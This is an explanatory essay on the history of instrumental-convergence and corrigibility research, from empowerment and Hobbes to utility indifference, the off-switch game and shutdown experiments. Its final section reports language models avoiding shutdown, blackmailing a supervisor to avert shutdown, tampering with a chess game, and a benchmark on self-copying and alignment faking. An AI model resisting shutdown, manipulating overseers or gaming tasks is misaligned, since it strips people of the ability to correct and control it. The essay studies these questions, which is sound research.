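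## Did anyone reach the same conclusion outside the debate about AI risk?

People outside the debate reached much of the same conclusion. Philosophers, economists and political scientists had argued that power and resources are useful to almost anyone, and in 2005 three researchers in England expressed a similar idea as a formula for machines. None of them said that a machine built for some other task would seek power unprompted and resist the people who run it. Two computer scientists came closer to saying this in 2011, but they presented their work at the same series of conferences as Omohundro.

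### Empowerment

Designers of adaptive machines usually write a utility function for one task and have to write another when the task changes. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), at the University of Hertfordshire, looked for a single function that would suit any animal or machine in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*. They noticed that animals strive for control, people and even states strive for money and power, and good players of the board game Othello try to keep many moves available. In each case, success leaves them able to do more things if they want to, which the paper calls empowerment.

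Their measure treats an agent's actions as a message and its later sensor reading as what arrives at the other end. If the agent takes a sequence of *n* actions, *A*ⁿ, and then reads its sensor, *S*, its empowerment is

E = max *I*(*A*ⁿ; *S*).

Here *I* is the mutual information, the number of bits that the reading gives about the actions. The maximum, which information theorists call the capacity of a channel, is over all probability distributions over the actions. Empowerment measures what the agent could do, so the agent doesn't have to act in the way that achieves this maximum.

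When chance plays no part, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different results that the agent can bring about and perceive. Suppose an agent on an open grid can sense its position, and at each step can stay put or move one square in any of four directions. Two steps allow 25 sequences of actions, but many of them end in the same place, so the agent can reach only 13 squares. From a corner, it can reach six. If the agent is switched off, all 25 sequences have the same result.

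| Situation, looking two steps ahead | Possible results | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Open grid | 13 | 3.70 bits |
| Corner | 6 | 2.58 bits |
| Off | 1 | 0 bits |

Klyubin and colleagues discussed an agent threatened by a predator. In a footnote, they suggested assuming that all actions have the same effect once the agent is dead, which makes its empowerment zero. An agent that tries to keep its empowerment high will therefore avoid being eaten if it can see the danger coming. They didn't discuss an off-switch, but the agent would avoid one for the same reason.

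Useful objects also raise empowerment. In five steps on an open grid, the agent can reach 61 squares, so its empowerment is 5.93 bits. A box it can push raises this to as much as 7.79 bits, because the agent can also choose where the box ends up. A box that won't move lowers empowerment slightly by blocking some paths. If the agent can't see the pushable box, the box adds nothing. *Empowerment*, a companion paper from the same year, adds that an agent could increase its empowerment by modifying its own sensors and actuators. The same formula therefore favors survival, useful resources and a kind of self-improvement.

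They offered all this as a useful motive, not as a hazard. Their slogan was "everything else being equal, keep your options open", and they hoped the motive would help agents survive in situations where evolution could adapt behaviour only through agents' deaths. They didn't discuss a machine in conflict with its operators.

The reasoning also differs. Klyubin and colleagues proposed building empowerment into an agent, which would then want options for their own sake, much as Hogan's fictional machine wants to survive, and not as a means to some other goal. Their formula also doesn't account for what the options are worth, whereas Turner and colleagues defined power as an average over goals. An agent that can set ten light switches, and see them, has 10 bits of empowerment even if the lights make no difference to anything. The formula also includes no other goal for the agent to protect.

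The paper comes closer to the argument in one remark, which is that someone who doesn't know what to do should, as a rule of thumb, choose actions that lead to "higher status, more power, money and control". The advice treats power as a means and would apply to people with all sorts of aims.

The Singularity Institute had published its own argument four years earlier, so the dates can't establish that Klyubin and colleagues were independent of it. They very likely were, because they built the idea from information theory, cybernetics and James Gibson's psychology of perception, and used none of the institute's vocabulary or examples.

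Later researchers have mostly kept to the original purpose. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) describes control over one's environment as a theme uniting various drives that help survival. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) extends the idea to groups. But *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) uses empowerment to measure the influence of a person who shares an environment with a robot.

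### Wanting power before knowing what it is for

In *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes gave a similar reason for seeking power. In the chapter *Of the Difference of Manners*, he denied that people have any final aim that would satisfy them. He argued that desire moves from one object to the next, so people try to secure the means to whatever they will want later. He had already defined power as a person's "present means, to obtain some future apparent Good" (reprinted in *Module 5*, a teaching text on power).

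Hobbes concluded that all mankind has "a perpetual and restless desire of power after power". He argued that even people content with moderate power may seek more, because they can't otherwise be sure of keeping what they have. Kings, who have the most power, secure it with laws at home and wars abroad. Once it is secure, they want different things, such as fame, ease and pleasure, or admiration for some skill.

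Hobbes's argument is about people in general, since it gives a reason why those with different final goals would seek the same means. He stated that reason himself, so finding it in his text is not the mistake Skinner warned about. But his premises only partly fit a machine like Omohundro's chess robot. The robot has one lasting goal and reason to protect it, while Hobbes's people keep replacing their goals. They also need more power because others might take what they have, whereas the robot would have reason to get more energy for chess even without rivals. His reasoning applies best to the risk of shutdown, because a robot whose operators might turn it off can't be sure of playing tomorrow with only the means it has today.

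Hobbes also thought that the desire for comfort and the fear of death and wounds tend to make people obey a common authority that can protect them. Submission is a sensible way to stay alive for someone no stronger than anyone else. A machine that could overpower the authority would have much less reason to submit.

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the philosopher John Rawls listed things that it is rational to want whatever else one wants. He asked which principles of justice people would choose if they didn't know their own wealth, talents or aims in life. He assumed that they were rational in the economist's sense of "taking the most effective means to given ends". Even without knowing their ends, they can still prefer to have more of what Rawls called primary goods: rights, liberties, powers, opportunities, income and wealth. He classed intelligence and health as natural primary goods,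 which society doesn't hand out directly.

Rawls's definition is very close to Bostrom's 2012 instrumental convergence thesis, and both lists include resources and intelligence. But Rawls used his list to work out what a fair share would be. The people in his theory accept limits on what they take because they need each other's cooperation, and a machine that could manage without people wouldn't have that reason. He also didn't ask whether people would resist changes to their aims. In the revised edition, he narrowed primary goods to what free and equal citizens need, which is a weaker basis for predicting what any rational agent would want.

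### Flexibility in economics

Economists made the value of open options precise. Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, studied people who choose a menu now and an item from it later. He assumed that they like a menu at least as much as any part of it, and allowed them to like two menus combined better than either one alone. Given one further condition, he proved, such people act as if they were unsure of their future tastes. They value a menu *M* at

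Σ max *U*(*x*, *s*),

where the sum runs over possible future tastes *s*, and the maximum is over the items *x* on the menu.

Suppose a diner is equally likely to want fish or steak tomorrow, and the right dish is worth 1 to them and the wrong one 0. A menu with only fish has an expected value of 1/2, and a menu with both has an expected value of 1. The same numbers apply to a crowd of diners who already know what they want, if half want fish and half want steak. The fish-only menu satisfies half the crowd, and the menu with both satisfies everyone. An agent that doesn't know its own future goals can therefore do the same calculation as an observer who doesn't know which goal an agent has.

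The two situations still lead to different behavior. A diner who knows she wants fish gains nothing from having steak on the menu, and wouldn't pay for it. A machine with a known, fixed goal is in the same position. To show that it would still seek power, one has to add that power helps it achieve that goal, a premise Kreps didn't need. He also started with a preference for flexibility and looked for an explanation, whereas the argument about AI has to show that most agents would have that preference.

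Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, dealt with uncertainty about the world instead of taste. Suppose that developing a valley would bring in $6 million, and that the valley left wild will turn out to be worth either nothing or $10 million, with equal probability. Someone who had to make a final decision now would develop it, because the wilderness is worth only $5 million on average. But if its value will be known next year and the delay costs nothing, waiting is worth $8 million on average, because they could keep the wilderness if it is worth $10 million and otherwise develop it for $6 million. Developing now would remove that choice, because development can't be undone.

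This holds even without a dislike of risk, as long as the decision can't be reversed and there is still something to learn. A permanent shutdown can't be reversed either, so a machine that expected to learn something useful would have a reason to put it off. That reason disappears once the machine has nothing left to learn, whereas Omohundro's robot would still have a reason to avoid shutdown because it would go on wanting to play chess. Economists writing about wilderness also had no reason to ask what the subject of a decision might do to influence it.

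### States that want to survive

In *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001), the political scientist John Mearsheimer reached a conclusion about power from assumptions about states. An essay on E-IR, a website about international relations, lists five: no authority stands above states to restrain them, great powers can attack one another, no state can be certain that others won't attack, states want to survive, and they act rationally.

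Mearsheimer inferred that great powers will seek ever more power, ideally until no rival can challenge them. Gowan's *A Calculus of Power* explains that they can't stop earlier because a state doesn't know how large a lead would be safe and can't predict how strong its rivals will be in ten or twenty years. The conclusion applies to democracies and dictatorships alike, whatever else they want.

Other scholars accept similar premises but expect much less conflict. According to *The Best Defense* in The National Interest, "defensive realists" think states will stop well short of dominance when geography, technology or social organization makes defense easier than attack. In Shulman's analysis of the AI drives, how far an agent goes in seeking power similarly depends on what it could gain by restraint.

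Mearsheimer's theory lacks the first step of the argument about AI. He assumed that states want to survive, whereas Omohundro derived the desire to survive from goals that don't mention it. Mearsheimer's states also seek power out of fear, and he granted that they need some reason to suspect that another state might be aggressive. His argument would fail if every state wanted only to survive and knew that the same was true of the others. But a machine built to make paperclips would want more metal even if there were no other agents to fear.

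### Agents that protect their own code

*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) derived a goal of survival from other goals, for machines. It started from AIXI, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent, which no real computer could run. AIXI considers every computable environment that fits its experience, gives more weight to simpler ones, and takes the action with the highest expected total reward. The usual model places the agent outside its environment, so nothing can damage it. Ring and Orseau put the agent's code inside the environment, where both the agent and its surroundings could change it.

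They also imagined a "delusion box", a device that lets the agent alter what its own sensors report. An agent that seeks reward can use it to show itself the maximum reward of 1 forever. Suppose the agent assigns probability *P* to the box existing and expects an average reward of *r* without it. Using the box is worth at least *P*, and leaving it alone is worth at most *Pr* + (1 − *P*), so the agent will use it once *P* exceeds 1/(2 − *r*). If *r* is 0.5, the agent will use the box once it is more than two-thirds sure that the box exists.

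After that, only a change to its code can reduce the agent's reward. In the simplest case, the environment might replace that code with a "simpleton", a program that does the same thing forever and gets no reward. The agent then receives a reward of 1 exactly when its original code is still running. An agent whose only aim was to preserve its code would have the same utility function, so the same behavior is best for both.

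Ring and Orseau compared three more agents:

- The goal-seeker tries to reach a particular state of affairs. It might first find a safe place in which to use the box, "by hiding, by eliminating threats, or by negotiating with the environment".
- The prediction-seeker tries to predict its own inputs. In a similar simple case it behaves much like the survival agent, although it faces a dilemma, because information that would keep it safe also exposes it to errors.
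- The knowledge-seeker tries to learn about its environment. It has no use for false readings, but it still protects its code, because a changed version might no longer choose intelligently.

Four different goals therefore lead to some form of self-protection, including protection of the goal itself, which is part of the code. The argument covers more than a single case, but it isn't a theorem about most goals. Ring and Orseau spoke of "statements" and "arguments" because they couldn't prove everything rigorously. They disliked the box mainly because agents that used it would stop doing their jobs. They recommended the knowledge-seeker as perhaps the best design for a general AI, but didn't ask what an agent that seeks to learn everything and protects itself might do to people.

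Their paper cites six works: two by Hutter, one by Orseau, a companion paper, and one each by Jürgen Schmidhuber and Ray Solomonoff. It cites neither Omohundro nor Yudkowsky. The companion paper, Orseau and Ring's *Self-modification and mortality in artificial agents* (2011), considers when an agent would choose to modify itself to its own detriment. The two men worked in Paris and Lugano, and their method clearly comes from Hutter's theory.

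The case that Ring and Orseau worked independently is still weaker than the case for the Hertfordshire group. Both their papers appeared at the 2011 conference on artificial general intelligence, and Omohundro had presented his drives at the 2008 one. Dixon-Luinenburg (2020), in a LessWrong entry, also points to an earlier argument by Yudkowsky, made on the SL4 mailing list, that AIXI would take control of its reward channel, which resembles the delusion box. Ring and Orseau may have known none of this, but people who read the same papers were discussing the question. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, cited both lines of work, Omohundro's and Orseau and Ring's. They showed that an ideal agent will keep its goals if it foresees the effects of changing itself and judges them by its present utility function.

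### The same discovery or its ingredients?

Most of these writers had only part of the argument. Hobbes and Rawls made it in general form, but applied it only to people and only to some of the means. Kreps, and Arrow and Fisher, showed mathematically why options are valuable to someone who is uncertain. Mearsheimer argued that seeking survival leads to seeking power, and Klyubin and colleagues described a machine that would avoid death without being told to. Only Ring and Orseau also described a machine that protects its goals.

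The protection of goals is probably missing elsewhere because nobody can directly rewrite the goals of a person or a state. Philosophers and economists could assume that people would continue to decide for themselves what they want. The question becomes pressing for an agent whose code can be edited, and Ring and Orseau reached it as soon as they let the environment change the agent's code.

The list overstates the number of separate discoveries. Mearsheimer belongs to a school that has long claimed Hobbes as a forerunner, and Rawls wrote in the social contract tradition that Hobbes helped to found. The list was also made with hindsight, so it leaves out everyone who thought about rational agents and never remarked that power is useful to nearly all of them, perhaps because it seemed too obvious.

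Even so, people reached the point about power while thinking about changing desires, fair shares, irreversible decisions, fear of attack and channel capacity. The idea is not hard to find if so many starting points lead to it, which makes it more believable that Omohundro, who knew economics well, found it without the institute's help. Recognizing it as a danger in machines was evidently harder. Klyubin and colleagues noted that a dead agent has zero empowerment, but the use they saw for this was helping agents avoid predators.

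## Where did research on AI systems that accept being switched off come from?

People who already knew the argument for instrumental convergence started the research on machines that accept being switched off. Between 2010 and 2015, Stuart Armstrong at Oxford and a group at the Singularity Institute, by then called MIRI, turned the argument into a design problem. Stuart Russell's group at Berkeley then proposed a very different solution, but took the problem from Omohundro and from MIRI's paper. Russell had worried about controlling AI since before the institute existed, but he says he didn't understand at first why control would fail.

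### Paying a machine to be indifferent

Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, imagined someone with a finger on a detonator, ready to blow up an AI at the first sign that it was turning against people. He pointed out that the AI could respond by taking control of the explosives or the person. He supported this point by citing Yudkowsky's chapter on global risk and his own forthcoming paper with Bostrom and others. He cited Omohundro for the claim that an AI would probably have a utility function.

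Armstrong's solution was to pay the AI exactly what it would lose by being destroyed. The designers tie the detonation to a chance event, such as a quantum measurement, and leave the AI's utility function *u* unchanged for every world in which the explosives don't go off. For a world *w* in which they do, they replace *u* with

*v*(*w*) = *u*(*w*) − *U*(detonation) + *U*(no detonation),

where the last two terms are the average utilities of the two branches, given everything that happened before the event. If the AI expects 100 from surviving and 0 from being destroyed, the formula adds 100 to the worlds in which it is destroyed. The AI then expects 100 either way and has no reason to spend anything on changing the odds. If it did turn against people, it would probably leave the explosives alone, because a plan with fewer steps is less likely to fail.

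The compensation is in utility, so the designers don't have to give the AI anything or understand its goals. Armstrong was attracted to the method because it didn't require that understanding. He warned that an AI able to rewrite itself might not keep the correction. It might also raise the value of turning against people in situations the correction didn't cover. *AI indifference through utility manipulation*, a post on LessWrong, suggests another use for the method. Designers could set a tiny chance that each of a question-answering machine's answers would be erased before anyone read it, and make the machine indifferent to the erasure. It would then have no reason to choose answers for their effect on readers.

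### The 2015 paper

*Corrigibility*, by Soares, Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Armstrong (2015), gave the problem its present name and form. The first three worked at MIRI, which supported the research, and Armstrong was at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom had founded. MIRI's *New paper* (2014) announced corrigibility as "a new problem area in Friendly AI research". Yudkowsky already had this aim in 2001, when he wrote that a Friendly AI shouldn't protect its current final goals from correction. *Corrigibility* added the question of which utility function would produce that behavior.

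They considered a machine with a shutdown button and listed five requirements for its utility function:

- The machine has reason to shut down if someone presses the button.
- It has no reason to prevent anyone from pressing the button.
- It has no reason to press the button itself or cause someone else to.
- It has reason to build other machines only if they also obey shutdown commands.
- Otherwise, it pursues its normal goal.

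Soares and colleagues wanted a machine that had no incentive to deceive its programmers or block the shutdown button. They objected to penalizing these behaviors because the machine would then look for forms of deception that the penalty didn't cover. They compared adding penalties to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a cooling element to counteract the heating coil.

A fixed reward for shutting down doesn't work. Suppose a machine expects 10 from its normal task. If it gets 3 for shutting down, it has reason to keep people away from the shutdown button, and if it gets 30, it has reason to make them press it, perhaps by doing something alarming. A reward of exactly 10 works only until the machine's prospects change. If they improve, it will expect more from carrying on and will start to protect itself.

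Armstrong's method avoids this by adjusting the payment. Let *N* be the machine's normal utility function and *S* one that rewards a safe shutdown. If someone presses the button, the machine receives *S* plus a payment of

E[*N* | not pressed] − E[*S* | pressed],

where both averages depend on the action the machine is considering. Soares and colleagues proved that such a machine does shut down when someone presses the button, and won't accept even a small loss to make a press more or less likely. But they also found two serious flaws.

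The machine has no reason to make the systems it builds obey a shutdown command. Suppose it is writing software for construction equipment. One version halts the equipment when someone presses the button, and the machine expects it to score 100 in normal operation. The other is slightly quicker to write and scores 101, but the equipment keeps running after a shutdown command, which *S* scores at −1,000. If someone presses the button, the compensating term cancels the −1,000 and brings the total back to 101. The machine therefore chooses the version that ignores the button, however bad the result of a failed shutdown would be.

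The machine also has reason to "manage the news". Suppose it gets 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If it only watches, it gets 5 on average. If it builds an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails, the button stays unpressed only after heads, so the average of *N* when the button isn't pressed is 10. The compensation for being shut down equals that average, so the machine gets 10 after tails as well. It therefore builds the arm and gets itself shut down half the time.

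Both flaws arise because the machine chooses its actions as if nobody will ever press the button. Soares and colleagues thought a different way of reasoning about the effects of actions might solve the coin problem. They were less hopeful about obedience in other machines, because the payment removes the machine's reason to care whether those machines obey. Armstrong's own version avoided that flaw but could still lead a machine to take bad gambles.

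The 2015 paper "Corrigibility" concluded that perhaps no simple combination of the two utility functions would meet all five requirements. Burden and colleagues say the paper demonstrated that every way of valuing the button press has bad consequences, but it proved this only for the schemes it examined.

Soares and colleagues took the incentive argument as given. They cited Omohundro, Bostrom's 2012 paper and Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter, but not Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI*. They credited Omohundro with the phrase "goal-content integrity", which is Bostrom's.

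### Interrupting a machine while it learns

A machine that learns by trial and error can come to avoid being switched off without reasoning about shutdown. In *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), Orseau and Armstrong gave the example of a warehouse robot that gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying in a box from outside. It rains half the time, and if the robot is outside when it does, the operator switches it off and carries it in, so it gets no reward. Going outside therefore earns an average of 0.5 per trip, less than the 0.6 for sorting, and the robot learns to stay indoors, though the operator never intended to teach it that.

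Orseau and Armstrong proposed treating an interruption as a temporary change in how the robot acts, as if the robot had made the change itself, and keeping that change from affecting what it learns. Some common learning methods, such as Q-learning, already do this. Q-learning scores an action by the best thing the robot could do next, even if something else happens. Sarsa, a similar method, scores it by what the robot actually does next, including anything the operator forces it to do, so the robot learns to avoid interruptions. They proved that Sarsa becomes safe to interrupt if it learns from the action the robot would have chosen without the interruption.

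The proofs require the robot to get enough uninterrupted practice, so early in training the button must sometimes have no effect. The chance that it works rises toward certainty as training continues. Orseau and Armstrong didn't know whether every learning method could be made safe in this way. They also left open the case of scheduled interruptions, such as an hour every night, which the robot should prepare for.

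"Safely Interruptible Agents" (2016) cited Omohundro and Bostrom for the concern that a superintelligent agent might resist shutdown. It proved that even an idealized agent, which learns to act well in any deterministic environment a computer could simulate, can be made interruptible. Maximizing reward therefore needn't lead to resistance if designers control what the agent learns from interruptions. But this agent also acts as if nobody will interrupt it again, so it presumably has no more reason than the agent in "Corrigibility" (2015) to make the things it builds interruptible.

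Orseau co-wrote the 2011 papers on agents that protect their own code. By 2016 he was at Google DeepMind and working with Armstrong, whom MIRI's *New paper* (2016) describes as a research associate of the institute. Their collaboration therefore connected Orseau's line of work, which started from Hutter's theory, with the one that began with *Utility indifference*.

### The off-switch game

In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues tried to give a machine an incentive to leave its off switch alone. Their robot is designed to pursue whatever the human wants, but it isn't sure what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and let the human decide whether to switch it off. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the same situation as a game in which chance first sets the value of the action. The human learns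 that value, but the robot knows only how likely each possible value is.

Suppose the action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4.

| The robot's choice | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 | 2 |
| Switch itself off | | 0 |
| Let an informed human decide | 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 | 6 |

Waiting is worth 4 more than the best alternative, so the robot gains by leaving the switch in the human's hands. In general, if *U* is the value of the action and the human always chooses correctly, the gain is the smaller of

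E[*U* | *U* > 0] × P(*U* > 0) and E[−*U* | *U* < 0] × P(*U* < 0).

In this example, the robot gains 6 by letting the human decide compared with switching itself off, and 4 compared with acting at once. The human's decision tells the robot whether the action is good, so neither gain can be negative, for the same reason that free information never has negative value in Good's theorem.

The result depends on the robot treating the human's decision as information about whether the action is good. If lightning shut the robot down 40% of the time, whether or not the action was good, waiting would be worth 0.6 × 2, or 1.2. The robot would do better to disable the switch and act, which would be worth 2.

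Human mistakes weaken the incentive in a similar way. Suppose the human makes the wrong choice with probability *e*, whichever choice is right. Waiting is then worth 6 − 10*e*, so it beats acting only if *e* is below 40%. More generally, if the robot thinks the action is probably good and the possible gain and loss are equal, it should wait only if the human is less likely to err than the action is to be bad. A robot that is 99% sure should leave the switch alone only if the human errs less than 1% of the time. A robot that is completely sure gains nothing by waiting, and it loses if there is any chance the human will err.

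Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used a more realistic model, in which people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. When the robot's beliefs about the action's value follow a normal curve with mean μ and variance σ², its gain from waiting is

σ² × *r* − |μ| × P(override),

where *r* measures how strongly the human's choice responds to the value of the action, and P(override) is the chance that the human goes against the robot's best guess. Greater uncertainty increases the first term. A strong belief that the action is good or bad increases the cost of being overridden.

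"The Off-Switch Game" argues that a robot shouldn't always defer to humans. A self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the child an off-switch, because the car has a clear task and the toddler is a poor judge of its driving. The paper also finds that making a robot more uncertain than the evidence justifies makes it less useful, especially when it has many actions to choose from. The game assumes the robot can learn about the action only from the human's decision. If it could learn about it another way, it might disable the switch, get the information and decide for itself.

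### What if the machine is wrong about what it is learning?

Soares and colleagues had considered uncertainty about goals nearly two years earlier and rejected it as a general solution. In their example, programmers tell a machine to maximize people's inner satisfaction and expect it to stop if they say they are dissatisfied. The machine is uncertain how to satisfy people, so it studies whether opiates or stimulants work better. It still resists anyone who tries to stop it from drugging people, because it has no doubt that it should maximize satisfaction.

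Carey (2017) illustrated this objection to the Berkeley approach with a numerical example in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*. CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the Berkeley group's general model of a machine that learns what a person wants while helping them. In the example, a robot can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50, and the human knows which. But in one robot out of ten, a programmer has reversed a sign, so the robot thinks the bad case is worth +54. Such a robot takes the risky action whatever the human says, because 2 and 54 are both more than 1.

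The loss of 50 occurs 5% of the time, so the average loss is 2.5, which is more than the human can gain back in the other cases. Adding an off-switch doesn't help if the robot can choose whether to obey it. The faulty robot is uncertain which case it is in, but the human's instruction can't correct an error in how it values both cases.

Programming the robot to obey the switch in all circumstances helps, because the human can then order the safe action and shut down any robot that takes the risky one, which gives an average of 0.9. But a faulty robot will avoid the situation in which the switch works if it can. Carey found that a robot with a simple form of utility indifference accepted the switch if avoiding it slightly lowered its utility, but avoided the switch if it could gain a little by doing so, for instance by putting the switch's parts to another use.

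The criticism seems right, because people need an off-switch most when designers have made a mistake without knowing it. It limits the Berkeley result but doesn't refute it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had listed errors in the robot's model as a subject for future work, and Carey thought their framework could probably accommodate a better design. He wanted a small, separately checked shutdown module that would work even if much of the rest of the system was wrong, and he wanted the robot to have no reason to remove it.

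### How Russell came to the problem

Russell's concern about the consequences of AI is older than the Singularity Institute. In *Human Compatible* (2019), he traces it to a scene in David Lodge's novel *Small World*, which he read after moving to Berkeley. A young literary theorist asks a panel of leading scholars what would follow if everyone agreed with them, and none has a ready answer. Russell thought someone should ask AI researchers a similar question, "What if you succeed?" He and Peter Norvig ended their 1995 textbook with a section on it, in which they mentioned good and bad outcomes but reached no firm conclusion.

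In 1994, Russell did not yet have the argument for instrumental convergence. He said in an interview, *Defining Intelligence* (Russell, 2017), that he had no good understanding then of why people would fail to control AI systems. He knew the comparison with gorillas, whose ancestors produced humans and might have regretted it. But gorillas didn't design humans, so the comparison couldn't explain what would go wrong with a machine that people had designed.

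Russell writes that by 2010 many people were considering whether superhuman AI might be a bad thing, but that they were "mostly outsiders rather than mainstream AI researchers". By 2013 he was convinced that the question belonged in the mainstream, but he doesn't say in that passage what convinced him. The word "outsiders" fits Yudkowsky and Bostrom, whose arguments were in print by then, but it would fit others too.

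When Russell described the history of the subject in a 2017 interview, he named Turing, Good, Minsky and Wiener, and called Wiener's 1960 paper "quite inspiring". He also credited Wiener and Turing in the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Stuart Russell*. He didn't mention Omohundro, Bostrom or the institute in the 2017 interview, but this doesn't show that they had no influence on him, since *The Off-Switch Game*, which he had co-written only months before, credits Omohundro with the point that self-preservation is an instrumental goal.

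Russell's best-known remark on the subject comes from a 2016 article in *Scientific American*. He and his coauthors repeat it in *The Off-Switch Game* as "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". The remark argues from a single case, but fetching coffee is so ordinary that the reader can easily substitute another errand. It isn't evidence of independent discovery, because the general argument had been in print for 15 years and the paper quotes the remark straight after Omohundro's version of that argument.

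Russell's solution has a clearer origin. In *Will AI rule the world?*, he told de Quetteville that he was listening to Samuel Barber's *Agnus Dei* on the Paris Metro when it occurred to him that AI's purpose should be to improve human experience, but that AI doesn't know what good human experience is. De Quetteville dates this to "nearly 10 years" before the interview, and *AI and Uncertainty* dates it to a winter evening in 2014. The 2014 date is plausible, since Russell writes that he was living in Paris that spring.

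Russell explained the idea to Fridman as a criticism of statistics, control theory and operations research, which all assume that someone gives the machine the correct objective. He thought nobody could do that reliably. The idea shows no obvious influence from utility indifference, which leaves the machine sure of its goal and compensates it for being stopped.

Russell had his own motive for working on the control of AI, and his group's answer was original. But he probably got the question of why a machine would resist being switched off from Omohundro's work or from people who were familiar with it. Nothing in these accounts shows that MIRI first drew him to the subject.

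### Shared ancestry and later work

The main papers have overlapping authors, institutions and references.

| Work | Institutions | Support or thanks | Named sources for the problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong, 2010 | Oxford | None stated | Yudkowsky and a forthcoming paper with Bostrom |
| Soares and colleagues, 2015 | MIRI, Oxford | MIRI | Omohundro, Bostrom, Yudkowsky |
| Orseau and Armstrong, 2016 | Google DeepMind, Oxford, MIRI | People at all three | Omohundro, Bostrom, the 2015 paper |
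| Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2016 | Berkeley, with one author also at OpenAI | Open Philanthropy, the Future of Life Institute, the US National Science Foundation and others | Turing, Omohundro, the 2015 paper |

Armstrong wrote or co-wrote three of the four papers. He also published *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (2015), about agents that manipulate how people teach them values, and again proposed an indifferent agent as the solution. The Berkeley paper is the most independent, but it compares its model directly with the 2015 shutdown problem. Some of its funding came from donors concerned with AI risk.

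The Berkeley group's technical method had precedents outside this circle. The group cites a 2014 model of digital assistants that infer a user's hidden goal and help achieve it. Tadepalli co-wrote it years before he worked with Turner on power-seeking. So engineers, for practical reasons, had already thought of machines that learn what someone wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues applied a similar idea to the off-switch after reading arguments that a machine would resist being switched off.

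Later researchers still use the 2015 paper. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, describe a corrigible agent as one that follows a human overseer's instructions without inappropriately influencing the overseer. Nayebi (2026), at Carnegie Mellon, starts from the five requirements of Soares and colleagues. He presents corrigibility as a more neutral target than human values as a whole, because designers can aim for a system that accepts correction without first specifying everything people care about.

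The Berkeley approach has continued too. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) examines a limit on what a machine can learn from watching someone act. Suppose a person who wants tea always goes to the kitchen, while one who wants coffee is equally likely to go to the kitchen or a café. If tea and coffee start out equally likely, seeing the person enter the kitchen raises the probability of tea only to two-thirds, even if people never make mistakes. The proposed remedy is for people to choose actions that reveal their goals and for machines to interpret those actions accordingly.

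## Would experiments on trained models have revealed it anyway?

Experiments on trained models would probably have shown engineers some cases of AI systems resisting shutdown or overstepping their instructions to finish a task. Those cases would have been much less likely to lead engineers to the general argument. Most experiments that found such behavior were designed to look for it, often by researchers who cite Omohundro or Bostrom. When similar failures turned up in 2026 without anyone looking for them, the investigators explained them in other ways.

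The experiments are on large language models. Developers first train them to predict huge amounts of text, then train them further, often by reinforcement learning, to follow instructions and complete tasks.

### Tests built to find it

The nonprofit Palisade Research published the best-known shutdown experiment in 2025. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) reports that the researchers gave 13 models a list of math problems and, partway through, warned each model that asking for the next problem would shut it down. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, avoided the shutdown and carried on between 88% and 95% of the time.

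The researchers were looking for this behavior. Palisade Research wrote in a fundraising appeal, *Help keep AI under human control*, that it expected models trained by reinforcement learning to pursue goals relentlessly. When it had an OpenAI model play against a strong chess program, the model tried to win by tampering with the game. Palisade also tested whether models would resist being turned off so they could keep pursuing their goals, the same reasoning Omohundro gave his chess robot. Palisade also had ties to MIRI's circle. It helped Nate Soares, the first author of the 2015 corrigibility paper, prepare for interviews about a book he had written with Yudkowsky.

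Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, published *Agentic Misalignment* in June 2025. It placed 16 models from several developers in fictional companies. In one scenario, the model learned that a supervisor planned to shut it down, and learned something embarrassing about that supervisor. Some models resorted to blackmail. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that Claude Opus 4 did so up to 96% of the time, and that Claude models since Haiku 4.5 never do so in this test. The scenario supplies both a threat of shutdown and a way to avert it, so it was evidently designed with self-preservation in mind.

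*Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer* (2025), by Yufei He and colleagues, took its title from Bostrom's example. Its benchmark has 76 tasks in six categories, including evading shutdown, making copies of itself and appearing aligned for strategic reasons. Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, trace these categories to the classic list of drives, citing both Omohundro and Bostrom. Some of the benchmark's prompts invite the behavior. In one, an AI organizing a climate conference is told to include steps "that humans may not immediately notice".

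Alparslan and colleagues ran the benchmark on OLMo-3-7B-Think, an open model whose developers released copies from many stages of its training. Another AI model judged whether each answer showed instrumental convergence.

| Stage of training | Answers judged to show it |
|---|---|
| After learning from example answers | 25% |
| After learning which answers people prefer | 38% |
| Early in reinforcement learning (highest point) | 46% |
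| Finished model | 12% |

The exact rates are unreliable, because a second judge agreed with the first on only 55% of the answers at the peak. The judges agreed on 88% of the finished model's answers, so the final decline is more certain. A developer who tested the model only before and after reinforcement learning would have seen the behavior decline and might never have known that it first increased.

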